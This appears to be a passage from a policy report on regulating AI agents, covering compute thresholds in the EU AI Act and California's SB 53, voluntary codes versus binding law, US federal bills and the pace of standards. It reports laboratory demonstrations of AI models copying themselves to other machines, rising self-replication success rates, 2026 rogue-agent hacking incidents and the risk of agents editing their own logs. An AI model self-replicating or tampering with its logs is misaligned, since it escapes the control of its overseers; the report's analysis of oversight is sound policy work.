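training operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

The model that copied itself to three other machines in Palisade's demonstration had 27 billion weights. A model of that size would have to train on about 62 trillion tokens to reach the EU's threshold and 620 trillion to reach the one in California's SB 53. The formula leaves out later stages of training, but it shows that a model able to replicate in a laboratory can still be well below SB 53's threshold.

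California's legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but it recorded in SB 53 that their models might pose catastrophic risks in future and require more legislation. Research is one reason to keep open-weight models available. The teams at Fudan, Palisade and Toronto all used them to study self-replication, and outsiders could not have done much of this work with closed models.

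Neither consideration justifies exempting a model that has replicated in tests. A threshold based on such a test would cover that model whatever its size and exclude most small models. For models already in circulation, duties can fall only on those who host, distribute or run them, and a criminal running a worm will not comply.

### Whether voluntary texts are enough

Supporters of voluntary texts, including several trade associations that responded to NIST, value their flexibility. According to WLRN, House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that Congress could not rush AI legislation. In Europe, Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the postponement gave Brussels more time but did not fix this.

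The EU's inquiry into the 2026 incidents supports the case for binding powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code of practice, and both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. They also handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin reports that the AI Office considered the documents insufficient and used its legal powers to request more. A voluntary text would not have given it those powers.

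Enforcement also depends on staff. The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Since July, the office has also been able to inspect some systems built on general-purpose models and impose periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*.

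SB 53 combines the two approaches. Large developers write their own safety plans, but the law requires them to follow those plans. Each plan must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards, so a voluntary standard can become enforceable once a company commits to it. California may also accept a federal guidance document in place of its own incident-reporting rules, if the document is at least as strict. A developer that chooses the federal guidance and then ignores it violates state law.

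The federal proposals would create stronger duties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would establish a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Status on 4 December 2026 | Who examines the models | What it would require |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | House discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for unintended actions against third parties |
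| MONITOR Act | New Senate bill from Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Government approval before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised House bill from Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

None of the three would override stronger state laws. In June, by contrast, a draft by Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte would have displaced state laws on model development for three years (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Obernolte co-sponsored the original FRONTIER Act but has not formally joined the revised one.

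Industry's preferences vary. Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises the draft as much weaker than FRONTIER and as a possible obstacle to stricter laws later. The Stop Rogue AI Act is the proposal closest to a standard for agents. It would have NIST write guidelines on tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do. Its sponsors announced it on 9 September but had not formally introduced it a week later.

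Voluntary guidance is adequate for methods that are still changing, such as how to monitor an agent. Duties that protect outsiders, such as stronger isolation or early warnings, are better candidates for law, because a company has less reason to volunteer for work that benefits someone else.

### The speed of standards and the growth of capability

A formal standard often takes 18 to 36 months, and a European harmonised standard has taken about six years on average to gain legal recognition. In Palisade's replication tests, the best success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. The rate has little room left to rise, but a committee that began work with the older model would have had an outdated view of the risk well before its first vote. Legislation can be slow too, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

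Of the main draft European standards for high-risk AI systems, only the one on quality management had gone out for public comment by early 2026. The draft on risk management alone had drawn more than 400 requests for reconsideration. CEN and CENELEC allowed six delayed drafts to skip a final vote and aimed to finish by the end of the year. The EU set fixed dates for the high-risk rules, so they will apply even if the standards are late again.

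The drafts address some features of agents. The risk management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy, and the cybersecurity draft covers the control of privileges. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that compliance will require limits outside the model. For example, an agent that summarises email should have a connection that can read messages but not send or delete them. However, OWASP's list of agent risks and a major survey of attacks on agents came too late for the January draft on cybersecurity. The Future Society, a think tank, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents".

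Slow consensus has advantages. An error in a harmonised standard could let unsafe products pass as compliant across the EU, and time for comment gives people outside the largest AI companies a chance to find it. Companies are also more likely to adopt a text they helped to write. Many useful requirements will outlast any particular model. For instance, an agent should not be able to edit its own logs, however capable it is.

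Interim guidance can come out much faster. NIST, NSA and CISA published their incident practices less than three months after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach. But all three agencies belong to one government, and early guidance can entrench a poor idea in contracts and products before anyone has tested it.

Standards and guidance can be used together. A standard could set the lasting requirements, such as isolation enforced outside the model, separate identities and protected logs, and refer to a list of test scenarios and attack methods that a technical body updates every few months. Guidance could apply until the standard is ready, with an expiry date so that someone has to check whether it still fits the agents in use.
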